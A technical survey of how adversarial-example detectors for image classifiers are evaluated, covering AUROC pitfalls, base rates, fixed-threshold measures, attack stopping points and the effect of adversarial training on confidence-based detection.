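Consider two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.90:

- Detector A gives 90% of attacked inputs a higher score than any clean input, and gives the remaining 10% a lower score than any clean input.
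- Detector B gives 10% of clean inputs a higher score than any attacked input, and gives the remaining 90% a lower score than any attacked input.

In both cases, 90% of the pairs are in the right order. But if the defender can flag at most 5% of clean inputs, detector A catches 90% of attacks and detector B catches none. If the limit is 20%, detector B catches every attack and detector A still catches 90%.

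The AUROC is the equally weighted average of the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates up to 5% make up only a twentieth of that range, so a detector can detect no adversarial examples there and still have an AUROC of 0.95. Half of the range is above 50%, where few systems could operate. One detector that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked had an ROC curve that crossed the diagonal only beyond a false-positive rate of 70%, which they called completely unusable in practice.

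Real detectors show the same problem in a milder form. Aigrain and Detyniecki tested confidence on two sets of misclassified handwritten digits. They made one set by covering part of each digit with a black patch and the other with the fast gradient sign method. The AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.863 and 0.856. But with a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified digits, confidence caught about 65% of the patched digits and only 32% of the attacked ones. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, confidence had an AUROC of 0.95 but caught just 49% of the attacked images with a threshold set the same way.

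Yan and Weng found a similar mismatch between the two measures when they compared scores for detecting errors on unattacked images. Plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.898, and a more elaborate score called DOCTOR had 0.887. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate was 58.7% for plain confidence and 90.7% for DOCTOR, although the DOCTOR figure had a spread of about 16 percentage points.

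When two ROC curves cross, neither detector is better at every false-positive rate. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* therefore calls one score more accurate than another only if its curve is at least as high at every false-positive rate. Under this definition, detectors A and B cannot be ranked. Their areas are equal only because the area averages over all false-positive rates, including some that the defender may never use.

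One remedy is the partial AUROC, the area under the curve up to a chosen false-positive rate. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) describes it as a natural response to the objection that the initial part of the curve matters most. Up to a false-positive rate of 5%, detector A has an area of 0.045 out of a possible 0.05, and detector B has zero. But the tester has to choose the cutoff, so the partial AUROC loses some of the convenience of a measure without a threshold.

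Statisticians also disagree about whether the full area weighs missed attacks against false alarms in the same way for every detector. Critics assume that each detector runs at its best threshold for any given relative severity of the two errors. Under that assumption, the area amounts to an average over different relative severities, with weights that vary by detector. This makes little sense, because the relative severity depends on the application and should be the same for every detector compared. Defenders reply that the area is a consistent measure of expected loss if the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen input rather than the best one available.

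### Rare attacks and false alarms

The proportion of alarms that are real attacks depends heavily on how common attacks are. AUROC does not reflect this, because every comparison uses one attacked input and one clean one.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is attacked, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacked, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. If π is the share of inputs that are attacked, the general formula is

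share of alarms that are real = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 8.7%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one clean input in 1,000. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* likewise concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that looks for break-ins on computer systems.

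On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 95% of this detector's alarms would be real. Some researchers, including Aigrain and Detyniecki, also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on how common attacks are, so its value applies only to the test set's mix of clean and attacked images.

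The attacker also partly controls the base rate by making repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A determined attacker can therefore still succeed when the base rate is low enough to make most alarms false.

### Which inputs count

Two testers can run the same attack on the same network, use the same score, and still report different AUROCs. One reason is that they may treat attacked images that the network still classifies correctly, and clean images that it misclassifies, differently. Attacked images are especially likely to keep their correct label on a defended network. The table shows what a perfect detector should do with each kind of input under three common test setups.

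| Input | Clean against attacked | Clean against successful attacks | Right against wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, classified correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clean, misclassified | Accept | Usually left out | Flag |
| Attacked, still classified correctly | Flag | Left out | Accept |
| Attacked, misclassified | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The effect of including failed attacks is easy to calculate, because the AUROC is an average over attacked inputs. If a share p of the attacks succeed, then

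AUROC(all) = p · AUROC(successful) + (1 − p) · AUROC(failed)

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of images, and the detector's AUROC is 0.60 for successful attacks and 0.85 for failed ones. The AUROC for all attacked images is then 0.75, even though the detector is much weaker on the images that fool the network. Failed attacks may be easier to flag because they often lower the network's confidence in the correct class without changing the label. Smith and Gal's mutual-information score, for example, did worse against single-step attacks when they counted only the successful ones.

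Including failed attacks makes little difference on an undefended network, where nearly every attack succeeds, but it can largely determine the AUROC on a defended one. In Bunzel's comparison, the average defended network keeps the correct label under attack for about 61% of the images it classifies correctly without one. An AUROC that includes these images mostly measures how well the detector flags failed attacks.

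Whether to include failed attacks depends on what the detector is for. An alarm on a failed attack helps an operator who wants to identify and block attackers, but it doesn't help a system that only needs correct labels, because rejecting the image discards a correct answer. Aigrain and Detyniecki kept only attacked images that the network misclassified. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, compared successful attacks with the correctly classified originals.

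The choice of clean images matters for the same reason. Networks tend to be less confident when they make ordinary mistakes, so a confidence-based detector flags many misclassified clean images. If these alarms count as false positives, the AUROC falls. For example, if the AUROC is 0.90 when all the clean images are correctly classified and 0.40 when all are misclassified, it is 0.84 when about 12.5% are misclassified, as in Bunzel's average network.

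An AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions measures something different, because the network's own predictions determine which inputs belong to each group. Critics have pointed out that this AUROC can rise as the network becomes less accurate. Suppose a network is right on three images, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and wrong on two, with confidences of 0.70 and 0.50. The right prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 0.83. If the network instead misclassifies the third image with the same confidence of 0.60, its accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, but the AUROC rises to 1.

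*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), which compared 523 ImageNet classifiers, defends the measure against this criticism. The less accurate network in the example has a real advantage, because a threshold of 0.80 separates all its correct answers from all its mistakes. Lower accuracy also does not raise the AUROC by itself. If every correct answer already has higher confidence than every mistake, the AUROC is 1 and cannot rise. The defence is sound, but the AUROC describes only how well the network's confidence sorts its answers, so a reader also needs the accuracy to know how many of them are correct.

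### Measures at a fixed threshold

The simplest alternative to the AUROC is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The tester chooses the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 5% of clean inputs, then reports the share of attacked inputs it flags. The tester should set the threshold on clean images used for nothing else in the test. Stutz and colleagues set it on the last 1,000 images of the test set and attacked the first 1,000. They had tried reading the threshold off an interpolated ROC curve, but this distorted the results considerably when they accepted close to 100% of clean images.

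Estimating a very low false-positive rate requires many clean images. With 1,000 clean images, a measured rate of 1% depends on the ten with the highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

Readers also need to check which class a paper calls positive. This report always calls attacked inputs positive, but Stutz and colleagues call correctly classified clean images positive, so their "99% true-positive rate" is a 1% false-positive rate here. Swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it can greatly change other measures, such as the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. If attacked inputs are positive, detector A has to flag every clean input to catch 95% of attacks, so this rate is 100%. If clean inputs are positive, detector A accepts 10% of attacks when it accepts 95% of clean inputs, so the rate is 10%.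 For detector B, the two rates are reversed.

The true-positive rate describes only the detector, but an attacker has to defeat the classifier too. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore report the attack success rate at N (SR@N), the share of targeted attacks that make the network predict the chosen class and also escape the detector when its false-positive rate is N%. Lower values are better for the defender. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that all the attacks produced the chosen class and the detector flagged 6% of them, or that 94% produced the chosen class and the detector flagged none of those.

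A system with a better detector can have a worse SR@N. Suppose 100 attacks on an undefended network all reach the chosen class, and the detector flags 60 of them, leaving an SR@5 of 40%. On a defended network, only 30 of the 100 attacks reach the chosen class, and the detector flags 6. The detector's true-positive rate on successful attacks is 20%, compared with 60% on the undefended network, but the SR@5 is lower, at 24%. So AUROC alone does not limit how often the whole system gives a wrong answer under attack.

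Stutz and colleagues use a related measure, the confidence-thresholded robust error. For a system that accepts an image when its confidence c is at least τ, they define

RErr(τ) = N_wrong(τ) / N_accepted(τ)

N_wrong(τ) is the number of test images for which some perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label with c ≥ τ. N_accepted(τ) is the number for which such a perturbation produces any label, right or wrong, with c ≥ τ. At τ = 0, the system accepts everything, so the measure is the ordinary robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy.

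In practice, the tester estimates both counts from the clean image and the strongest attack found. For each image, Stutz and colleagues ran several attacks with many restarts and kept the adversarial example with the highest confidence. Suppose a system accepts 95 of 100 clean images and misclassifies 3 of those 95. The attacks then find versions that the system accepts but misclassifies for 40 of the other 92 accepted images and for 1 of the 5 rejected images. The error is (3 + 40 + 1) / (95 + 1), or about 46%.

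The image that the system had rejected counts in both the numerator and the denominator because the attack turned a harmless rejection into an accepted mistake. It counts even if the network had already misclassified the clean version, a case that a test restricted to successful attacks on correctly classified images would leave out. The robust error also includes ordinary mistakes on clean images that the system accepts. It is therefore stricter than a detection rate, but a high value may reflect an inaccurate classifier as well as a weak detector.

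### Whether to report AUROC

Stutz and colleagues left the AUROC out of their main results because they considered it unacceptable to reject a significant share of correctly classified clean images. They fixed the threshold to reject at most 1% of these images, so the rest of the ROC curve was irrelevant to their purpose. Because the threshold depends only on clean images, they could also compare different defences without adjusting it to each attack.

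Their supplementary results show how much the choice of measure can matter. They trained several versions of a network to be less confident about attacked images, varying ρ, a setting that controls how quickly confidence should fall as the perturbation grows. They then attacked each version by maximising its confidence in a wrong class. These are some of the results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

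| Network | AUROC | Robust error, rejecting at most 1% of correct clean images | Robust error without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.17 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial training | 0.55 | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated, ρ = 1 | 0.74 | 43.0% | 82.4% |
| Confidence-calibrated, ρ = 6 | 0.64 | 32.8% | 72.1% |

ρ = 1 is clearly the better setting by AUROC, but its robust error is 10 percentage points higher than at ρ = 6. The two networks made similar numbers of mistakes on clean images, so clean accuracy explains little of the gap. Part of the gap exists because the attacks changed fewer labels at ρ = 6. The AUROC does not reflect this advantage, because Stutz and colleagues counted only successful attacks when they calculated it.

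The AUROC still has practical advantages. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* describes researchers with hundreds of possible disease markers, too many to compare their ROC curves by eye. They can use the area under each curve to select a few promising markers, then examine those curves in full. Someone developing a detector can do the same when comparing many scores, layers and settings. The AUROC also uses every clean image in the test set, while a true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate depends heavily on a few of them.

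No single threshold suits every application. Stutz and colleagues allow 1% false positives, while Bryniarski and colleagues report results at 5% and 50% (SR@5 and SR@50), so readers cannot compare these results directly. Readers can compare two AUROCs without agreeing on a threshold, provided the testers used the same attack, budget and rules for which inputs to include. Bryniarski and colleagues also publish the full ROC curve, which lets readers look up the detection rate at the false-positive rate their own system can tolerate.

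## Why does the same detector score differently on PGD and on minimum-norm attacks?

The scores differ mainly because the two attacks stop in different places. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the class boundary, where the network's confidence is low, so a detector that flags low confidence catches it. PGD continues past that point and often leaves an undefended network more confident in the wrong class than in its correct predictions, so the same detector's AUROC can fall below 0.5.

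### Confidence along the path of an attack

PGD's usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on how far each wrong class leads or trails the true class y:

L = −log p_y = log( 1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y) )

With only two classes, the lead of the wrong class over the true one determines both the confidence and the loss.

| Lead of the wrong class | Predicted class | Confidence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
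| −4 | True | 0.982 | 0.02 |
| 0 | Tie | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.881 | 2.13 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.982 | 4.02 |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.9997 | 8.00 |

As an attack pushes an input from the true class into a wrong one, the loss keeps rising, but the network's confidence falls and then rises again. A minimum-norm attack aims for the point where the wrong class's lead over the true class is just above 0, which is where confidence is lowest. At a lead of 4, the network is exactly as confident in the wrong class as it originally was in the true one, and PGD continues to a lead of 8 or more if the budget allows it.

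With more than two classes, the loss would be just as high if the network spread its probability over several wrong classes. The gradient explains why one of them usually dominates:

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1

∂L/∂z_j = p_j for each wrong class j

Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.2 and two wrong classes have 0.7 and 0.1. Raising the logit of the more probable wrong class increases the loss seven times as fast as raising the other's, so the more probable class's lead tends to grow.

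The AUROC depends directly on the confidence at which the attack stops. If every attacked image had the same confidence c, the AUROC of a detector that flags low confidence would equal the share of clean images with confidence above c. Suppose half of the clean images are above 0.99 and a tenth are above 0.9999. An attack that stops at 0.99 then gives an AUROC of 0.5, and one that stops at 0.9999 gives 0.1.

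When attacked images differ in confidence, the AUROC is the average, over the attacked images, of the share of clean images with higher confidence. For example, Kalita and Singh measured an AUROC of 0.37 for confidence under PGD at 2/255, so on average only 37% of the clean images had higher confidence than an attacked image.

How far an adversarial example ends up past the decision boundary depends more on the attack's settings than on which attack is used. PGD with a budget barely large enough to change the label produces examples near the boundary, as minimum-norm attacks usually do, and a Carlini-Wagner attack with a large κ produces examples far beyond it.

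### Raising the confidence of a minimum-norm attack

Changing the parameter κ moves the attack's stopping point and keeps the rest of the attack the same. Bahat and colleagues compared κ = 0 with κ = 8 on 5,000 ImageNet images. At κ = 8, the wrong class is about 3,000 times as probable as the runner-up. The perturbations were hardly any larger, but the AUROC of plain confidence fell sharply.

A detector based on Monte Carlo dropout also did much worse at κ = 8. When Bahat and colleagues gradually raised κ on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs of the dropout detector and of confidence dropped to around 0.5 or below for both targeted and untargeted attacks. The dropout detector probably failed because switching off random units rarely changes the prediction for an image far past the decision boundary.

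Beyond a certain point, confidence barely rises as an attack goes further. Doubling the lead in the two-class example from 8 to 16 raises the confidence only from 0.9997 to 0.9999999. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) illustrates this with a photograph of an arctic fox, which the network ResNet-50 classified correctly with a confidence of 0.99. Three adversarial versions, optimised well past the point of success, had the same confidence but very different activations for the classes. Attacks reported only as reaching "99% confidence" may therefore be very different.

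### Why reversing the score does not help

If PGD makes a network too confident, a detector could flag high confidence instead of low. Schweighofer and colleagues tested a version of this idea with entropy. They trained ensembles of ten networks and attacked one network in each, using the fast gradient sign method and PGD with the same L∞ budget of 8/255. They kept only images that the attacked network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

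The single-step attack raised the entropy of the attacked network's output, but PGD lowered it below the clean level, so that network's entropy did worse than chance at detecting PGD examples. The entropy of the whole ensemble's average output still rose slightly under PGD, presumably because the other nine networks did not fully share the attacked network's confidence. Both attacks had the same budget, so their opposite effects on the attacked network must come from how each one used that budget.

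Schweighofer and colleagues then treated low uncertainty, rather than high, as the sign of an attack. The entropy of the attacked network, which had been worse than chance, became the best score for detecting PGD. They did not propose this as a defence, because it requires knowing in advance that the attack has made the network very confident. An attacker could also constrain the attack to keep the entropy close to its original value.

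For a detector that uses only confidence, the attacker can simply weaken a finished PGD attack. Suppose the perturbation δ gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9999, and the network's confidence in the clean image was 0.97. The attacker tries images of the form

x + tδ, with t between 0 and 1

As t increases, the probability of the wrong class changes continuously from nearly 0 to 0.9999, so at some value of t it is exactly 0.97. The other classes then share only 0.03, so the network predicts the wrong class with the same confidence it had in the right one. This perturbation is smaller than δ and still within the budget.

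If an attacker does this for every image, the attacked set has the same confidences as the clean set, apart from small changes when pixels are rounded. The AUROC is then 0.5 whether the detector flags low or high confidence. Using two thresholds to flag both extremes doesn't help, because any rule based on confidence alone flags the same share of clean and attacked images. The method works for every image whose clean confidence is above 0.5, if PGD can make the network at least that confident in a wrong class.

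Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, had already tried to make the softmax output of adversarial images match that of clean images. They ran an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 with an added penalty that kept the output's KL divergence from a uniform distribution close to the clean average. This divergence is log K − H(p), where K is the number of classes and H(p) is the output's entropy, so the penalty effectively kept the entropy close to its clean average.

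| Allowed distance from the clean average | Attacks that succeeded | L2 size of perturbation | L∞ size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.43 | 0.081 |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% | 1.38 | 0.103 |
| ½ standard deviation | 63% | 1.08 | 0.101 |
| ¼ standard deviation | 70% | 2.82 | 0.153 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that attackers could bypass the softmax detector, but concluded that doing so makes the image visibly worse. The extra distortion may be due more to their search method than to the detector. Their success rate rose when they tightened the limit from a half to a quarter of a standard deviation, which should not happen if the search finds every possible solution. Even without a limit, the perturbation's L∞ size was more than twice the now-standard 8/255. Bahat and colleagues found a much smaller increase in distortion at κ = 8, which also suggests that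 a confident wrong answer need not require much extra distortion.

### Detectors that find confident attacks easier

Some detectors that use more than the network's output show the opposite pattern. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) rounded the activity of units in a late layer to a few levels and trained a support vector machine to recognise unusual combinations. Lu and colleagues found that adversarial images which the network misclassified with high confidence produced more abnormal activity and were easier to detect. Low-confidence DeepFool images were sometimes hard to detect.

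Lu and colleagues added a confidence rule to catch attacks their detector missed. The rule rejects an image if the second-highest probability is more than a quarter of the highest, which is equivalent to a logit margin below log 4, or about 1.39. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 7% of clean images and 44–63% of images from four attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the support vector machine. The average confidence was 69–75% for the attack images and 95% for clean ones.

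Combining the confidence rule with the inner-layer detector depends on that detector forcing attackers to stay near the decision boundary. When a small neural network served as the detector instead, the L0 and L2 attacks against it kept an average confidence of 96–97%. The confidence rule rejected only 4% of the L0 attacks and 5.5% of the L2 attacks, a lower rate than for clean images.

A more systematic test comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*. Their detector masks one pixel at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted class c changes:

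φᵢ(x) = p_c(x) − p_c(x with pixel i masked)

Near a boundary, some pixels matter a lot, so the values of φ vary more than for a clean image. Yang and colleagues measured this variation with the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles. The method failed on confident attacks, as would be expected if the softmax is so saturated that masking a pixel barely changes the probability. So they also measured the variation for units in the middle layers, where they expected some uncertainty to remain, and trained a logistic regression to combine the results.

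They compared ML-LOO with three other detectors on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network:

- KD+BU combines the density of clean training images around an image's inner representation with uncertainty measured by dropout.
- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) estimates how many dimensions the neighbourhood of that representation has.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from the representations typical of each class.

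The Carlini-Wagner attack used κ = 0 for low confidence, κ = 50 for high confidence, and a random odd number from 1 to 29 for each image in the mixed set. The corresponding PGD budgets were 0.005, 0.03, and a random multiple of 1/255, up to 8/255. Yang and colleagues trained the detectors separately for each attack, using 1,000 images from its mixed set and their originals, and tested them on other images. The AUROCs were as follows.

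| Detector | Carlini-Wagner, low | Carlini-Wagner, mixed | Carlini-Wagner, high | PGD, low | PGD, mixed | PGD, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.829 | 0.606 | 0.753 | 0.834 |
| LID | 0.445 | 0.649 | 0.816 | 0.578 | 0.812 | 0.935 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.966 | 0.578 | 0.813 | 0.962 |
| ML-LOO | 0.711 | 0.840 | 0.988 | 0.767 | 0.953 | 0.996 |

All four detectors did best on the high-confidence attacks, where plain confidence does worst. On the mixed Carlini-Wagner attacks, the three older detectors scored no higher than 0.649. ML-LOO scored considerably higher, but at a false-positive rate of 5% it caught only 42% of these attacks, while the others caught 6–17%.

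The detectors score much higher when the attack has a single setting. Trained and tested on one standard Carlini-Wagner attack, LID reached an AUROC of 0.990 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.962. They seem to learn what images from one stopping point look like, and mixing stopping points removes that regularity.

Yang and colleagues also trained the detectors on the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested them on five others. LID and ML-LOO both scored at least 0.984 on the three that look for a minimum-norm perturbation (DeepFool, the Boundary attack and JSMA). On PGD, LID scored only 0.763 and ML-LOO 0.879. On the fast gradient sign method, they scored 0.610 and 0.796. The norm may explain part of the gap, since PGD and the fast gradient sign method were the only L∞ attacks. But a change of norm does not by itself make a detector fail. Both detectors were trained on an attack that minimises the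 L2 norm, and they still detected JSMA, which minimises the L0 norm (the number of pixels changed).

A more recent detector also detects PGD attacks relatively easily. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether a network reaches its answer the same way it does for trusted images. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how the loss on each image's predicted label responds. If the network relies on the same features for two clean images, their losses should rise and fall together. The network may label an attacked image "airplane" because of features that genuine airplanes do not share, so that image's loss should follow theirs less closely.

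To detect adversarial examples, Keenan and colleagues turned the correlations between losses into distances and used the UMAP algorithm to place similar images close together. They scored each test image by its average distance from the ten nearest trusted images. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Attack | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Many gradient steps within a budget | 0.982 |
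| AutoAttack | Standard ensemble of four attacks | 0.972 |
| Square | Random changes, without gradients | 0.888 |
| Fast gradient sign method | One gradient step | 0.880 |

The two strongest attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, were the easiest to detect. One plausible explanation is that a stronger attack makes the network rely more on features that clean images do not share. But the two results are not fully independent, because AutoAttack starts with a variant of PGD and runs its other attacks only on the images that this variant fails to get misclassified, which are few when the network is undefended.

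Keenan and colleagues give no budgets or step counts with these results, so a reader can't tell how far past the boundary each attack went. This version of the detector also needs all the test images at once, so a system that must judge each image as it arrives could not use it. Having all the images together can also help the detector when the attacked images resemble one another.

### Reading a table of AUROCs by attack

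A column headed "PGD" or "Carlini-Wagner" is hard to interpret without the settings that determine where the attack stopped.

| Setting | Tends to stop near the boundary | Tends to stop far past it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε, for PGD | Barely enough to change the label | Much more than enough |
| Number of steps, for PGD | Stops as soon as the label changes | Runs every step |
| κ, for Carlini-Wagner | 0 | Large |

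The tester should report the norm along with the budget, and the step size along with the number of steps. For a Carlini-Wagner attack inside a fixed ball, the tester should also say whether κ caps the loss, since without a cap the attack can keep increasing the wrong class's lead, as PGD does. The median confidence of the clean and attacked images would be the most direct information, and few readers could work it out from the settings alone.

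An average AUROC over attacks hides important differences between them. Aigrain and Detyniecki's detector has an AUROC of 0.95 against DeepFool and 0.144 against BIM. The average is 0.55, which suggests that the detector barely works against any attack. Adding two more minimum-norm attacks, each with an AUROC of 0.95, would raise the average to 0.75 for the same detector. In Yang and colleagues' transfer test, LID's average over the five attacks is 0.87, partly because three of them are minimum-norm attacks.

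Attackers choose their own settings, so the lowest AUROC in a table is more informative than the average. But the lowest AUROC covers only the settings tested. A detector could score well at κ = 0 and κ = 50 and still miss attacks at κ = 5, so a curve of AUROC against κ or ε is more useful than a longer list of attacks.

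## Does adversarial training make confidence a usable signal?

Adversarial training makes confidence far more useful for detecting PGD attacks, which make an undefended network more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. The benefit shrinks when an attacker searches for high-confidence mistakes using the full perturbation budget used in training. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be less confident on both clean and attacked images, which by itself does not help a detector.

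### Why confident mistakes should be rare

Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones. A mistake has a loss of 0.92 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.4, and a loss of 4.61 if the probability is 0.01. A network that keeps its average loss low under attack can therefore make only a few confident mistakes, though it may make many hesitant ones. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) derived a guarantee from this observation in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*.

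With ε for the perturbation budget, a network has what they call (p, q, ε)-separation if

Pr[ some x′ within ε of x gives a wrong class a probability of at least p ] ≤ q

where x is a random image. For example, (0.9, 0.05, 8/255)-separation means that an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make the network at least 90% confident in a wrong class for at most 5% of images.

The proof has three steps:

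1. If a wrong class has a probability of at least p at x′, the true class has at most 1 − p.
2. The loss at x′ is then at least −log(1 − p), and so is the worst loss within the budget.
3. Let L̄ be the worst loss within the budget, averaged over images. This is the quantity that adversarial training minimises. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average L̄ can reach a value a in at most a share L̄/a of cases.

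Together, these steps give

q ≤ L̄ / ( −log(1 − p) )

If L̄ is 0.5, at most 22% of images can have a nearby mistake with a confidence of 0.9, and at most 11% can have one with a confidence of 0.99. For mistakes of any confidence, the limit is 72%, and Wu and colleagues show that this limit cannot be lowered without further assumptions. They therefore expect an adversarially trained network to make many low-confidence mistakes and few high-confidence ones, so a confidence threshold could help detect them.

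Separation alone does not make confidence informative. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 never makes a confident mistake, but its confidence is the same for every image. The low loss rules this case out, since such a network's loss is always 2.30.

The loss must also be low on new images, where adversarially trained networks often do much worse than on their training images. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 93.0% accuracy under PGD on its training images and 45.6% on test images. The network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies about 54% of test images under PGD. Each mistake has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so L̄ is at least 0.38. At a confidence of 0.9, the formula's upper bound on q is therefore at least about 16%.

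### Attacks that search for confident mistakes

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on this CIFAR-10 network and an undefended counterpart. They modified the attacks to look for confident mistakes, because an attacker who knows about a confidence threshold would do the same. With a budget of 0.030, just under 8/255, they found a mistake with a confidence of at least 0.9 for 26 of 300 test images on the adversarially trained network and for 277 on the undefended one.

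To measure how well a threshold works, they then ran PGD on 1,000 correctly classified test images, targeting every wrong class with ten random starts and 100 steps, and kept the most confident mistake for each image. The table shows the share of images for which the attack produced a mistake, the share for which that mistake also passed the threshold, and the share of clean images that the threshold rejected.

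| Network | Budget | Confidence threshold | Mistake found | Mistake accepted | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 0.010 | 0.90 | 11.0% | 2.2% | 13.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.010 | 0.99 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.020 | 0.90 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 10.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.020 | 0.99 | 21.7% | 3.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.030 | 0.90 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 10.0% |
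| Adversarially trained | 0.030 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 23.5% |
| Undefended | 0.010 | 0.90 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 2.8% |
| Undefended | 0.010 | 0.99 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 7.4% |

At a budget of 0.010, a threshold of 0.90 catches 80% of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network. At 0.030, it catches only 14% while rejecting 10% of clean images, which is barely better than rejecting images at random. A stricter threshold catches 54% at this larger budget, but it also rejects almost a quarter of the clean images, all of which the network had classified correctly.

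The true result at 0.030 may be worse, because the attack probably missed some of the network's mistakes. It changed the label of 34.7% of the images, whereas ordinary PGD at 8/255 changes the label of about 48% of the images that the network of Mądry and colleagues classifies correctly. Confidence was a similarly weak signal on the adversarially trained network that Stutz and colleagues attacked.

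Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure at large budgets. The PGD attack used in training may explore only a small part of the ball, so the network never learns to give low confidence in the rest of it. The ball may also be too large for the training goal to be realistic, since it includes images covered in almost random noise. They propose requiring correct answers only within a radius of about 0.01 and low confidence beyond that. Later training methods use a similar idea and aim for low confidence on attacked inputs.

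### Searching nearby for a confident answer

A system can also try to correct a suspicious image instead of rejecting it. If mistakes are hesitant, a more confident point nearby may have the right label. The method of Wu and colleagues, called Highly Confident Near Neighbor, looks for the point z that solves

maximise maxᵢ pᵢ(z) − λ|z − x| subject to ‖z − x‖ ≤ r

The first term favours confidence, and the second keeps z close to the image x that the system received. For each class, the system in effect runs a targeted attack, raising that class's probability as far as it can within the radius r. It then returns the class with the best result. The attacker may already have moved the image by ε, so the search can end up ε + r from the original. The network must have good separation over that whole distance.

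Wu and colleagues set λ to 0 and both the attack budget and the search radius to 0.010. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images towards each of the nine wrong classes. Of the 9,000 attacks, 352 changed the label and the other 8,648 only lowered the network's confidence in the correct label. The search corrected 94 of the 352 mistakes and introduced 27 new ones among the rest. With the budget and radius both at 0.015, it corrected 114 of 469 mistakes and introduced 20 new ones.

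The gain is modest, and the search takes a lot of computation, with 500 gradient steps for each of ten classes, or 5,000 per image. The attacks also maximised the network's confidence at the attacked image rather than the result of the search. A better attack would look for an image whose whole neighbourhood favours the wrong class.

### Calibration and separation

Much of the evidence on adversarial training concerns calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a network has a confidence of 0.9 in each of 100 predictions and 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 0.2. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

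ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful detector. Suppose a network's confidence is 0.99 in every correct prediction and 0.98 in every mistake. If it makes many mistakes, it is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.985 perfectly separates the mistakes from the correct predictions. A network that is right 60% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5.

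*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) contains the largest comparison. It compares 71 robust networks from RobustBench, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with undefended networks of the same architectures. It tests them on clean images, PGD images and images from the Square attack, which makes random changes within a budget until the label changes. The average calibration errors on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

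| Networks | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

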